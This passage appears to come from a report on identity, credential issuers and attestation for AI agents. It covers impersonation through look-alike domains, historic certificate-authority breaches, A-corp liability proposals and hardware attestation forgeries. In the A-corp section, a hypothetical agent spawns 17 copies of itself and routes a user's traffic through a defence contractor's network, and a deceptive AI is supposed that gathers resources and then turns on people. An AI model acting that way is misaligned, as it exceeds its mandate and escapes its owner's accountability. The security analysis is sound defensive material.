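Agent issuers could easily repeat this history. Under ANS, the public CA that signs an agent's web certificate must check from several locations, but the Forum's rules do not bind the registration authority when it validates the domain for the private identity certificate. If the authority checked from only one location, an attacker who fooled it might get an identity certificate and call other agents in the supplier's name. A new operator's registration also cancels the old one. That is right when the domain has really been sold, but an attacker who controlled the traffic for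 a few minutes could use the rule to cancel the real supplier's registration. Anyone building on ANS should require checks from several locations from the start, and probably a waiting period before the old registration is cancelled.

### The $50,000 invoice

Domain checks can work correctly and still let a fraud through. In an example from Courtney and colleagues, a payment agent must decide whether to send a supplier $50,000. An attacker has registered payments-supplier.example.com, which looks like the supplier's domain, and runs an agent there. Suppose the attacker also registers the agent with ANS.

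| Check | Required by ANS? | How the impostor fares |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the domain, at registration | Yes | Passes, because the attacker owns the domain |
| Web certificate (Bronze) | Caller's choice | Passes |
| Certificate fingerprint in signed DNS records (Silver) | Caller's choice | Passes, because the attacker publishes and signs the records |
| Entry in the transparency log (Gold) | Caller's choice | Passes until somebody gets the registration revoked |
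| Version number | Yes | Passes, because the attacker chooses it |
| Web certificate with a company check | No | Fails, unless the attacker registers a company with a similar name |
| Legal Entity Identifier | No | Fails if the authority confirms whose code it is; otherwise the attacker can copy the real supplier's |
| Record of past dealings | No | Has none, like any honest newcomer |
| Comparison with the domain in the supplier's contract | Outside ANS | Fails |

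Courtney and colleagues deliberately keep the entry requirements low. They list the two certificates as their defence against impersonation. These stop an attacker from posing as the supplier's exact domain, but not from using a look-alike domain, because that is a different name which the attacker has legitimately registered.

The comparison with the contract works because it uses something the company knew before the instruction arrived. Similarly, when an invoice lists new bank details, a careful accounts clerk phones the supplier on the number already on file. A payment agent could follow a similar rule and never take a payee's domain from the message that asks for the money. This rule doesn't help with a first purchase, when nothing is on file. The buyer then needs someone else to have linked the domain to a company, and needs to know how they checked that link.

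### A version number that the operator chooses

A buyer could learn a lot from an agent's software version if anyone verified it, but under ANS nobody checks that the declared version matches the running software. The authority and the monitors check only the domain, its DNS records and the files that describe how to call the agent.

The version number is still somewhat useful as a dated public record of what the supplier declared. If a customer's auditor approved version 1.0.0 and the supplier later admits to changing the model in March, the log will show that the supplier registered no new version. That may help in a lawsuit, but not when an agent is deciding whether to pay.

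Web certificates used to have a field for an "organizational unit", such as a department. CAs had no good way to verify what applicants put in it, and the CA/Browser Forum banned the field starting in September 2022. In ANS, the agent's name in the identity certificate similarly combines a domain the authority has checked with a declared version it hasn't. One signature covers both, so a relying party can't tell from the signature which was checked.

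The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry guidance document, handles this better by giving the agent a stable identity and treating the model version and a fingerprint of the code as separate claims. A company can require proof that the loaded model matches a signed description, and block the agent from high-impact actions without it. A later section discusses how far such proof can be trusted. An issuer that can't get this proof should at least label the model version as the operator's own statement.

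### Whether permissions belong in the credential

In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask what metadata is essential for an agent. Sharif (2026), in *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, proposes a certificate that would name the owner and the hosting platform, and give the agent a trust level from 0 to 4 and a list of capabilities such as "read_data", "pay" and "approve_po". The certificate could also limit how many times agents may pass authority down a chain, and give the address of a "kill switch" that halts the agent. An agent needs level 3 to make payments. Level 4 covers actions such as deleting data or making large payments, and a human must approve each one.

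With permissions in the certificate, the supplier's gateway would not have to query the furniture maker's systems to check what the purchasing agent may do. But every change in permissions would require a new certificate, and permissions change more often than identities. Sharif suggests lifetimes of 90 to 365 days for agents that run continuously, so an old certificate could remain valid for months. If the furniture maker withdrew its agent's power to pay, it would also have to get the old certificate revoked and rely on every supplier to check for the revocation. Capability names like "pay" also don't specify an amount.

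Two details of the format make this worse. Sharif marks the new fields as non-critical, so software that doesn't recognise them accepts the certificate and ignores the limits. If the capability list is empty, only the trust level restricts the agent. Sharif advises against empty lists in live systems, but leaving a field blank is a common mistake, and here it would grant the agent more power than filling it in.

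It is also unclear how an issuer would check these statements. A CA can test from outside whether an applicant controls a domain, but only the furniture maker knows whether its agent may approve purchase orders, and only the supplier can decide what the agent may do on the supplier's system. The Coalition for Secure AI keeps identity and permissions "deliberately decoupled", and separates an agent's baseline rights from rights someone has lent it for a task. One agent may serve several people with different powers, so a single list of permissions in its certificate would be wrong for most of them.

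Web certificates carry a permission of sorts, because they state what the key may be used for, such as identifying a server. That works because the purpose rarely changes and the CA can vouch for it. An agent's credential could state similar limits, such as that the agent never makes payments. A temporary permission, such as one to spend $5,000 on hinges this week, belongs in a token that expires with the order.

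### Tying an agent to a registered legal entity

If the hinges never arrive, the furniture maker needs someone to sue, and a domain name may not identify anyone. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law should require agents to act through a registered company.

Arbel and colleagues begin with a man who lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility. Arbel and colleagues see two problems here. "Thin" identity means tracing each action to a responsible human, while "thick" identity means picking out an AI actor with stable goals, so that the law can penalise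 it directly.

Their answer to both is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The owner would give a private key to a managing AI, which could then issue limited tokens to other agents. In the home internet case, one copy's token might let it inspect the network settings but not change them, and another's might let it spend up to $100. A national registry would record each A-corp's owners and public keys. A supplier's agent would check a signature against the registry in well under a second, much as a browser checks a certificate. The state, or a body it appoints, would act as the root CA.

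The registry could also list permissions, for example that an agent may commit its company to at most $10,000 until a certain date. The company could then change the entry without replacing a certificate, which avoids one problem with Sharif's design. However, a supplier could look up the buyer's spending limit before quoting a price.

Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had the chance to check who ran it. In some transactions, the buyer and seller both prefer anonymity, and some people would rather not know who runs an agent. Arbel and colleagues would therefore have the law require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them, as banks must check their customers. A business that failed to check could share the liability. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and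 health care.

The argument for thin identity is strong. Courts can't decide whether anyone was negligent until they know whose agent was involved, and people who might be liable have a reason to hide their connection to it. Arbel and colleagues would also identify A-corps by number, which would deal with Carroll's trick of registering a famous name.

However, a registry's records are reliable only if someone checks them. Britain's company register did not require directors to verify their identities until November 2025. As Arbel and colleagues note, companies formed in the United States are currently exempt from reporting their owners to the federal government. The proposal is also unsettled on how much outsiders would learn. In one passage, changes of ownership must be publicly recorded to take effect, but in another, the owner's identity stays hidden from trading partners unless investigators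 need it.

Liability is another weak point. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they put into the company. Someone could run risky agents through many A-corps with almost no money in them. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold owners personally liable in some cases, and that cautious trading partners will avoid companies that couldn't pay for the damage they cause. But that caution doesn't protect the pedestrian. A stolen key would also be serious, because the law would treat anything signed with it as the company's own act. Hardman similarly criticises certificates for depending on a single secret, and suggests requiring several signatures for important decisions, such as those of three out of seven board members.

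Thick identity is more speculative. The idea is that AIs need money and computing power to achieve any goal, so those running an A-corp would share its keys only with AIs whose goals match theirs. Companies that chose badly would run out of resources and disappear, and the survivors would act like single agents and respond to fines. One objection is that this treats AIs as if they had human desires, but Arbel and colleagues answer that it requires only goal-directed behaviour. Another is that a deceptive AI could build up resources lawfully and then turn on people. They reply that assets held in a registered company are easier to watch and confiscate, and that lawful trade gives AIs something to lose. If A-corps came to own much of the economy, they say, governments could tax them and restrict what they do. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has instead argued for banning businesses run by algorithms,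 because he thinks criminals would gain most from them and would register them wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues would counter this by controlling access to American markets and computing power.

Nobody has tested whether AI-run companies would organise themselves this way. A government could still adopt the registry for thin identity alone, with ordinary companies as the registered owners, and leave the rest until there is evidence.

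US government guidance so far is closer to that narrower version. In its August post, NIST wrote that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of "the user or system operating the agent". That wording would tie the purchasing agent to somebody, but it doesn't settle whether that is the employee who asked for hinges, the furniture maker, or the platform that rents out the agent, and the supplier needs to know which of them will pay.

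## Choosing who may issue credentials

On the web, a company's name is only as safe as the weakest CA that browsers trust. The company can publish a DNS record listing the CAs allowed to sign for its domain, and since 2017 every public CA has had to check for that record before issuing. This prevents honest mistakes, but an attacker who has taken over a CA's signing system can skip the check.

### The DigiNotar breach

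Dutch notaries founded DigiNotar in 1998. By 2011 it was signing certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm Fox-IT, gives the fullest account of DigiNotar's collapse.

The intruder got in on 17 June 2011 through two public web servers running outdated software with known security holes, then reached a database in the office network, apparently with a password left in a configuration file. The servers that issued certificates were in a secured room, on a part of the network with no direct connection to the internet. On 1 July the intruder reached them by tunnelling through machines already compromised, and could then operate them through a remote desktop. After some days of experimenting, the intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

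DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without releasing the key. This didn't help much, because the intruder could send the module signing requests without stealing a key. Staff had to activate each key with a smartcard, but DigiNotar had almost no records of when they did. Some keys were clearly active, since the system was using them to sign routine lists of revoked certificates.

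Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder had compromised all eight DigiNotar servers that managed certificate authorities. They identified 531 false certificates, for names including Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA. There may have been more, because DigiNotar stored its logs on the same servers and the intruder had deleted or altered records there.

DigiNotar discovered the breach on 19 July, after an automated test that had stopped working came back into service. The test compared issued certificates with the company's administrative records, and they didn't match. Staff revoked the false certificates they could find and found more over the following week. By the end of July they believed they had contained the problem, but they had missed a certificate covering every Google subdomain.

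From 4 August, attackers used that certificate on a large scale against people in Iran. They probably fed false addresses to DNS servers, so that people trying to reach Gmail landed on an imitation of Google's site. The victims' browsers checked the certificate's status with DigiNotar's server, which returned it as good. The server's records show queries from 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address. The attackers could probably read their victims' mail and use it to reset passwords on other services.

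The attack was discovered because Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

### What the removal did to Dutch services

Microsoft removed two DigiNotar roots from its trust list on 29 August. The Dutch government found it much harder to stop relying on the company. At a press conference on the night of 2 September, the government announced that it would ban and replace all DigiNotar certificates. The trade publication CIO reported that there were 57,956 across different sectors of the country.

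The interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, expected to replace the website certificates within days but warned that automated links between computers would take longer. The vehicle registry, for example, exchanged data with the police and insurance companies, and all of them had to switch certificates at the same time or the links would fail. Forstrom (2011), in *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise*, wrote that Microsoft would hold back a further blocking update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's "explicit request". Dutch Windows users therefore had to install the update by hand or go without protection that the rest of the world received, because their government's systems weren't ready.

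DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011) relayed a newspaper report that most government sites had nearly gone offline. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, the government in effect told citizens to go back to pen and paper. Payments, the railways and Schiphol airport kept working, and Fox-IT found no evidence that anyone had misused the government's certificates. Van der Meulen's *DigiNotar* (2013) argues that the problem became a disaster partly because oversight was weak and there was no effective plan for limiting the damage.

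Nearly all agent traffic runs without a person watching, and this kind of traffic took longest to repair after certificate authority failures. A person who sees a browser warning can phone the supplier, but a purchasing agent whose credential stops working may stop ordering. A company that depends on agents should therefore arrange a second issuer in advance and check that its main suppliers already accept it.

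### How signing power escapes

An attacker doesn't always need to break into the issuer, because issuers share their power with partners and customers.

Comodo, one of the largest CAs, let outside partners check applicants and order certificates. On 15 March 2011, an intruder got into one partner's account, created a new login and ordered nine certificates for sites including Gmail, Yahoo and Skype. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) stresses that its own servers and keys remained secure. Comodo caught the fraud almost immediately through an internal check and revoked all nine certificates.

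Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) criticised Comodo for trusting partners whose network security it did not oversee. Comodo had also signed the breached partner's certificates directly with a root. If it had used a separate intermediate certificate for each partner, browsers could have blocked every certificate issued through the breached partner by blocking its intermediate. Instead, Mozilla had to write individual serial numbers into Firefox, and it asked Comodo to adopt separate intermediates. Carleton's Workload Authorization Grant applies the same principle to agents by having the platform run a different issuer for each customer. In ANS, the registration authority is in much the same position as Comodo's partner, so anyone who breaks into it can probably obtain certificates without attacking a CA.

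In August 2011, the Turkish CA TURKTRUST mistakenly sent intermediate certificates to two customers who should have received ordinary ones. IBTimes UK's *Google Uncovers Unauthorised Certificate for Google.com* says this happened during a software migration. The holder of an intermediate certificate can sign for any website, according to Google's *Enhancing digital certificate security* (2013). The mistake went unnoticed for 16 months, until one of the two was used to sign a false Google certificate, which Chrome blocked on 24 December 2012. Princeton CITP's *Turktrust Certificate Authority Errors Demonstrate The Risk of "Subordinate" Certificates* says the Turkish government controlled the intermediate certificate used to sign it and had also audited TURKTRUST.

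CNNIC, which runs China's domain registry, deliberately delegated its power to issue certificates. It gave an intermediate certificate to MCS Holdings, whose contract allowed it to sign only for domains it had registered, but the certificate contained no such limit. MCS put the private key into a proxy, a device that intercepts encrypted connections by posing as the destination site, and in March 2015 Google found unauthorised certificates for its own domains. CNNIC (2015) replied that MCS had used them only for tests inside its laboratory. Langley (2015), in *Maintaining digital certificate security*, reported that Google had no evidence to the contrary, but Google still stopped trusting CNNIC's roots. Mozilla's *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates* faulted CNNIC for giving an unlimited certificate to a company with no documented practices, and for not overseeing how it stored the key.

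Browsers check only the certificate, so they could not enforce the contract with MCS. An agent platform that lets a business partner sign credentials should therefore state in the partner's certificate which names the partner may sign for and that it may not appoint further signers. Gateways then have to enforce those limits and refuse any credential whose limits they cannot interpret.

### How many issuers, and for which names

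Suppose gateways everywhere trust 100 issuers, any of which can sign for any agent, and each issuer has an independent 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year. The 0.5% figure is illustrative. The chance that at least one issuer is compromised that year is 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 39%. With 8 issuers, it is 1 − 0.995<sup>8</sup>, or about 4%.

The table shows the chance that an attacker gains the power to impersonate the furniture maker's agents.

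| Arrangement | In one year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 issuers, each able to sign for anyone | 39% | 99% |
| 8 issuers, each able to sign for anyone | 4% | 33% |
| Any number of issuers, only one of which may sign for the furniture maker | 0.5% | 5% |

In the last row, the number of other issuers doesn't matter to the furniture maker. If there are 100, there is still a 39% chance that one of them fails this year, but the failure harms only that issuer's own customers.

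Real compromises are not independent. The intruder at DigiNotar left the same Persian phrase that was found after the attack on Comodo, which suggests that the same attacker may have been involved in both. DigiNotar's eight CA servers all belonged to one Windows domain, and one administrator account worked across it, so counting them as eight separate issuers would be misleading. Similarly, eight agent issuers that all rent the same signing service should count as one. Shared weaknesses make a year with no compromises somewhat more likely, but they also make it more likely that many issuers are compromised at once.

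A short list also makes each issuer harder to remove. If 8 issuers of equal size divide all agents between them, removing one cuts off an eighth of all agents. In 2011 Mozilla considered advising users to stop trusting Comodo, but recognised that this could break a significant portion of the legitimate web. Limiting each issuer to its own names is better than shortening the list, because it reduces the danger without making any issuer too big to remove.

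The X.509 format has long had a field, called name constraints, for limiting which names a CA may issue certificates for. Browser makers can also impose such limits. After an intermediate certificate under the French government agency ANSSI was misused in 2013, Chrome accepted ANSSI's certificates only for French domain endings. Few commercial CAs have limits like this because they sell to customers worldwide.

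Agents are better suited to name limits, because an operator can sign for its own agents under its own domain. AIMS works this way when it uses SPIFFE identifiers. A supplier checks a credential from furniture.example only against that trust domain's keys, so a breach at another company doesn't let anyone impersonate the furniture maker. ANS could end up closer to the web if several registration authorities set up private CAs and a buyer installs all their roots without limits, because each of those CAs could then sign for every agent the buyer meets.

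Someone still has to record which issuer may sign for which name. If that record is in DNS, an attacker who takes over a company's account at its domain registrar can change it. But such an attacker can already pass a CA's domain check, so limiting issuers this way doesn't create a new weak point.

### Seven candidates

| Issuer | Incentive | Reach | Power to exclude | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
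| The operator's own organisation | Needs to keep its own agents apart | Its own agents, wherever they run | Can shut them down | A dishonest operator vouches for itself |
| Model developer | Wants to avoid scandal, but loses income with each customer it bans | Agents that use its models through its own service | Can cut off the model | Knows who pays the bill but perhaps not who gave the order |
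| Cloud or agent platform | Wants other services to admit its customers' agents | Agents it hosts | Can stop the program | One breach exposes every customer |
| Domain registrar or CA | Earns fees from each name or certificate | Anyone with a domain | Can revoke the credential, but the agent keeps running | Cheap checks and careless partners |
| Payment network | Loses business if fraud drives merchants away | Agents that pay through it | Can block payments | A few companies decide which agents may trade |
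| Government | Protects the public, but may also want to watch it | Everyone under its laws | Can fine, ban and prosecute | Abuses its signing power, and nobody can remove it |
| Non-profit | Exists to serve as many as possible | Anyone who passes an automated check | Can revoke the credential | Runs short of money, or checks too little |

The operator knows the most about its own agents, including which program it started and which employee requested the task. An outside issuer would have to rely on the operator for both facts. But a fraudulent operator will lie about them, so someone else has to vouch for the operator. That means checking a company perhaps once a year, which is far less work than checking every agent it starts.

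Model developers have the strongest means of stopping a bad agent, because an agent can't plan its next step without a model. They lack this power over agents that run on models anyone can download. An agent may also use models from several developers in one task, and it is unclear which developer should sign its credential. A developer that was also the main issuer could favour agents built on its own models.

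Cloud platforms can issue credentials easily, since they already start and stop the programs they host. But Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform has no incentive to identify agents it doesn't control. If each platform serves only its own customers, an agent running on someone's own hardware has no issuer.

Registrars and CAs can reach agents whose operators own domains. They have long put volume first, but they are used to outside supervision. Browser makers have stopped trusting even large CAs, such as Symantec and Entrust. No comparable group exists to supervise agent issuers, so relying on registrars and CAs would be considerably more dangerous for agents than it is for websites today.

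Payment networks have got furthest in practice. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for some cards from two large banks. It lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank recognise that an agent made the purchase. Because merchants and banks already depend on the network to settle disputes, it has a clear reason to check agents carefully, and merchants have a reason to accept its judgement. This doesn't help agents with tasks that involve no payment, such as reading a medical record or booking a meeting.

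For most companies, the best choice is probably to sign their own agents' credentials and have a separate party vouch for the company. A payment network can add its own approval for payments. A small business that rents its agent would need its platform to sign the credentials, preferably through an issuer limited to that customer.

### Governments as issuers, and who can refuse them

Governments are the obvious party to vouch for companies because they keep the company registers. It is much riskier to let them sign agents' credentials directly, or to force others to accept the issuers they choose. The European Union has already debated forced acceptance of issuers for website certificates.

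Under eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identity, national authorities approve CAs to issue a special kind of website certificate that names the legal entity behind a site. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a revised law whose Article 45 would require browsers to recognise these certificates and show the identity to users. Supporters wanted people to know whom they were dealing with online. They also objected to a few mostly American companies deciding which European CAs could do business.

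In November 2023, hundreds of security researchers, along with Mozilla and other organisations, criticised the text, which barred browsers from imposing security requirements beyond those in EU standards. They argued that a browser would be unable to remove a CA that a government wanted to keep, and that a single member state could use such a CA to intercept traffic throughout the EU.

The final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, still requires browsers to recognize these certificates and bars extra mandatory requirements for them. But its preamble lets browser makers choose how to protect encryption and check domains. A browser maker with substantiated concerns about a breach may also take precautions, provided it notifies the authorities. If the national authority investigates and decides not to withdraw the certificate's status, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

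The DigiNotar case supports the critics. The Dutch telecoms regulator had registered the company to issue legally recognised signatures and ended that registration on 14 September 2011, sixteen days after Microsoft first removed DigiNotar roots. The comparison is imperfect because the two decisions covered different kinds of certificate. Still, the Dutch state was a major customer of the issuer it supervised, and it had good reasons to want more time. If a browser maker had been required to wait for the regulator, its users would have been exposed for longer.

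For agents, the preamble suggests a workable division of responsibility. A state-approved issuer could confirm that furniture.example belongs to a particular registered company, and the supplier could decide for itself which keys to accept from that company's agents. Any law that requires suppliers to recognise an issuer should let them stop recognising it immediately, without permission, when they suspect a breach.

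The United States has not proposed a public issuer of this kind. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence agencies, discussed the need for a common identity system that covers AI agents. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) described the requirement as a digital "birth certificate". The requirement concerns agents on the government's own networks, and Cossa's office planned to begin testing tools that autumn. This is the easy case, because one government runs the agents, issues the credentials and controls the systems that check them.

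The birth certificate metaphor is also a little misleading. A state issues a birth certificate once and it stays true for life, but an operator may change an agent's model or permissions within a week.

### The missing Let's Encrypt

Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute in Australia, found that technical standards for agent credentials are mature but that no widely trusted issuer exists to make the credentials meaningful. They see Let's Encrypt, whose free certificates became nearly universal, as the closest model. In their view, nobody has both the standing to bring the parties together and a way to fund an equivalent for agents. They suggest that a standards body might do it with government money, but none has taken this on.

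A free issuer for agents would fill a real gap, but it would have a harder job than Let's Encrypt did. A computer can check control of a domain at almost no cost, and an operator that only wants to prove that can already use Web Bot Auth without a new issuer. Strangers mostly want to know which person or company is responsible for an agent, and checking that takes documents and sometimes human judgement. A free issuer would have to find money to pay for this check or leave it out.

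If agents did not have to be tied to a verified principal, identities would be easy to produce in bulk. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or almost 90 agents per person. One person running 90 agents may be harmless, but if all 90 recommend the same hinge supplier, a buyer could mistake them for 90 separate customers. Reid and colleagues propose tying every agent to a verified principal so that others can see when many agents belong to one person. Doing this without publishing everyone's name would take careful design.

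Being a non-profit doesn't guarantee independence. The certificate authority CNNIC was a non-profit run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015). A non-profit that issues credentials to agents would need several funders and a board that no single government or AI company could control.

Let's Encrypt also had help that an agent issuer would lack. When it started in 2015, IdenTrust, an established CA, signed its intermediate certificates, so browsers accepted them before adding Let's Encrypt's own root. Agent gateways keep separate lists of trusted issuers, so each bank and supplier would have to add the new one. Few will bother until many agents carry its credentials. The most promising way to start may be for a few large gateway providers to agree on a common list before anyone builds the issuer.

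## Checking what software an agent is running

The hinge supplier may know which company runs the purchasing agent and still not know which program is placing the order. A version number doesn't prove which program it is, because the operator chooses the number. Remote attestation gives better evidence, because the hardware records what software the computer loaded and signs the record.

### How a machine proves what it loaded

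Suppose the furniture maker runs its agent on a rented server. The server's processor has a trusted execution environment (TEE), which encrypts the agent's memory so that even the server's administrator should be unable to read it. Chip makers sell this as confidential computing. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has one for its AI chips. Before taking an order, the supplier's gateway could check the agent like this:

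1. The gateway sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. When the agent started, the processor computed a measurement of the software, a short value that would come out differently if anyone had changed a single character of the program. It now puts this measurement and the random number into a report.
3. The hardware signs the report with a key that should never leave the chip.
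4. The gateway checks the signature and follows the key's certificate up to the manufacturer's root certificate.
5. The gateway checks that the manufacturer has not revoked the key and that the chip has its latest security updates.
6. The gateway compares the measurement with the value it expects for an approved program.

The last step is harder than it looks because someone has to publish the expected value and someone has to have read the program behind it. If the furniture maker wrote its own agent, the supplier has only the furniture maker's word for what the value stands for. The supplier can tell that the program hasn't changed since last week, but not whether it is any good. Cloud customers have a similar problem. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual (a blockchain company that uses TEEs), explains that Google publishes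 the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines but not the source code. Customers can confirm that they have the file Google intended, but they would have to reverse engineer it to find out what it does.

Step 4 makes the manufacturer a certificate authority. Intel certifies that a key is inside a genuine Intel processor, and everyone who relies on the report trusts Intel's root certificate. No equivalent of a browser's root program supervises Intel in this role, and a customer who loses confidence in Intel has few other chip makers to turn to.

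Chip makers can fail in the ways CAs do. According to Unmitigated Risk's timeline of confidential computing flaws, Google found in February 2025 that AMD was using an insecure hash to validate signatures on microcode, the low-level code inside its processors. An attacker could load malicious microcode that the chip accepted as AMD's own. Stolen keys have caused more trouble, on servers and on phones.

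### Forged reports from Intel, AMD and Nvidia servers

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private company showed how to steal the keys that sign these reports. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

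The traffic is encrypted, but an observer can recognise repeated values because these server chips always produce the same output when they encrypt the same data in the same location. The researchers matched these values to recover an Intel key from a single signing operation, on a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. According to the Ritual essay, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

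That key belongs to one processor, but it can be used to certify other keys. The researchers could use it to sign a report about any software on any computer, including one with no TEE. The customers who mistakenly received intermediate certificates from TURKTRUST could similarly issue certificates for any website. In one demonstration, the researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A gateway that accepts reports from any up-to-date Intel server therefore relies on every owner of such a server not to forge them.

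On AMD's newest server chips, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine. An attacker could steal an agent's credential key this way and then pose as the agent. With Nvidia, they used the forged Intel report to present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. They could then run AI workloads with no protection while passing Nvidia's check. One of the applications they broke was a front end for a language model.

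Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) statement said that such physical attacks remain out of scope. Intel had taken the same view of WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks on older memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for announcing no plans for mitigations, and AMD repeated that answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update could not change how existing chips encrypt memory, so servers with those chips will have the weakness for as long as they are in use.

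The vendors have a point, because they designed these chips for data centres, where the operator keeps strangers away from the machines. The Hacker News (2025) also reported no sign that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. But many customers buy the technology so that they don't have to trust the operator. An Ars Technica article (copy on Wombatech, 2025) criticised "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among the companies that use it.

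The out-of-scope defence doesn't cover Fabricked, an attack on AMD servers that needs no physical access, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD sells SEV-SNP to protect customers from their cloud host, but a malicious host could use Fabricked to read and change a customer's protected memory and to forge attestation reports. The researchers said the attack worked every time.

### Who has the machine

The essay separates two things that people often confuse: what software a machine is running and who physically controls it. An attacker would struggle to get a recording device past the guards at a Google data centre but could easily use one on a machine at home. A report of what software a machine is running is therefore much more useful if it also shows where the machine is.

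The three largest cloud companies differ in what proof they give of a machine's software and location. For Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines, the essay found no signature from Google showing that the machine was in a Google building. Anyone could run the published firmware on their own Intel server and get a report that looked the same. Google's Confidential Space service does supply a signed token, but only for software packaged in containers. Microsoft does sign a statement of location, but the processor measures a layer of Microsoft's software, which in turn measures the customer's. Amazon's Nitro is the simplest, because Amazon signs a single document covering both the software and the location. However, Nitro lacks a TEE's memory encryption, so the customer has to trust Amazon outright.

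Intel has published a method for any hosting company to sign for the processors it controls, but the tools had not shipped when the essay was written. Chuang and colleagues report that some projects are already moving to location checks or to lists of individual processors known to be in secure locations. A supplier that wants to use attestation for large orders should insist on one of these. Neither would help if a government secretly ordered the cloud company to cooperate. The essay also discusses this risk and the risk of orders to chip makers, though it describes the second as speculative.

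### Leaked keys in Android phones

Android phones have produced attestations for years, so criminals and hobbyists have had time to find the weak points. Starting with Android 8.0, phone makers had to install a Google-supplied attestation key in every phone, according to the Android Developers Blog (2019). Each batch of phones shared a key. Google's compatibility rules, in a copy hosted by Unplugged, require makers to share each key among enough phones that nobody can use it to identify an individual phone, and 100,000 phones per key is acceptable.

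Some phone makers handled attestation keys carelessly. They should have encrypted each key file so that only one phone's secure hardware could open it. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes how unencrypted files, intended for testing, ended up in phones on sale. Anyone who extracts such a file can load the key onto another device and produce attestations that look genuine. These files are now bought and sold, and some buyers want them to get modified phones past apps' security checks.

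Google found the web's methods of revocation too inflexible for attestation keys, so it publishes its own list of revoked keys, which every verifier has to check. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* says that Google usually adds a leaked key within several days, but may take longer if the revocation would affect many phones or if those phones can securely receive new keys. If a thief copies a key that 100,000 phones share, Google must either revoke it, which makes the honest owners' phones fail the check, or let the thief keep passing. Browser makers faced the same choice when they considered removing a large CA.

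Remote key provisioning avoids most of these problems. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) explains that each phone generates its own key pair, and the factory collects only the public key. Once the phone is online, it uses the private key to request attestation certificates from Google, which generally last up to two months. The factory no longer handles private keys, so it can't leak them, and Google can revoke one phone without affecting the others. Google can also refuse new certificates to phones running software it knows is compromised, and resume issuing them once the owner installs a fix.

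Bires expected the change to be compulsory in Android 13, but according to Google's current documentation it was still optional in Android 15. Only phones that launch with Android 16 have to do without factory keys, and older phones can't replace theirs. Anyone designing keys for agents should start with the remote method, because devices sold before a later switch would stay in use for years.

Verifiers can also make mistakes. Some phones older than Android 7.0 produce attestations in the normal format but sign them with a key published in Android's source code. A gateway that checked the signature but not the root certificate would accept a forgery from anyone. An attacker can also add a certificate with false details to the end of a genuine chain, so the gateway has to read the details from the right certificate. Google recommends using its verification library, which seems wise.

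At least one agent proposal already depends on these keys. *Aegon* (2026) would have AI agents on Android phones sign a receipt each time they access web content. If Google revokes a phone's key, new receipts fail, but receipts the system has already verified stay valid. This is convenient for honest users, but if a thief used a stolen key for a week before Google noticed, the receipts accepted that week would also stay valid.

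### AIMS and Drake's registry

In AIMS, Kasselman and colleagues call this check a posture assessment. It can draw on hardware evidence, records of how the software was built, settings, or the operator's own assertions. One signal may be enough for a low-risk agent, but riskier agents may need several. The result can affect whether the agent gets a credential, what the credential contains and how long it lasts. AIMS leaves almost all of these choices to the company that issues the credential.

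This flexibility is reasonable inside one company, since the people who set the policy also bear the losses. It helps an outside supplier much less, because two agents could present similar AIMS credentials when one is backed by a hardware report from a guarded data centre and the other by a line in a configuration file. If companies want outsiders to rely on their checks, they should at least state in the credential which kind of check they did and when.

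Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, would instead put every agent at one of five levels, depending on where it keeps its key.

| Level | Where the agent keeps its key | Limit on creating more identities |
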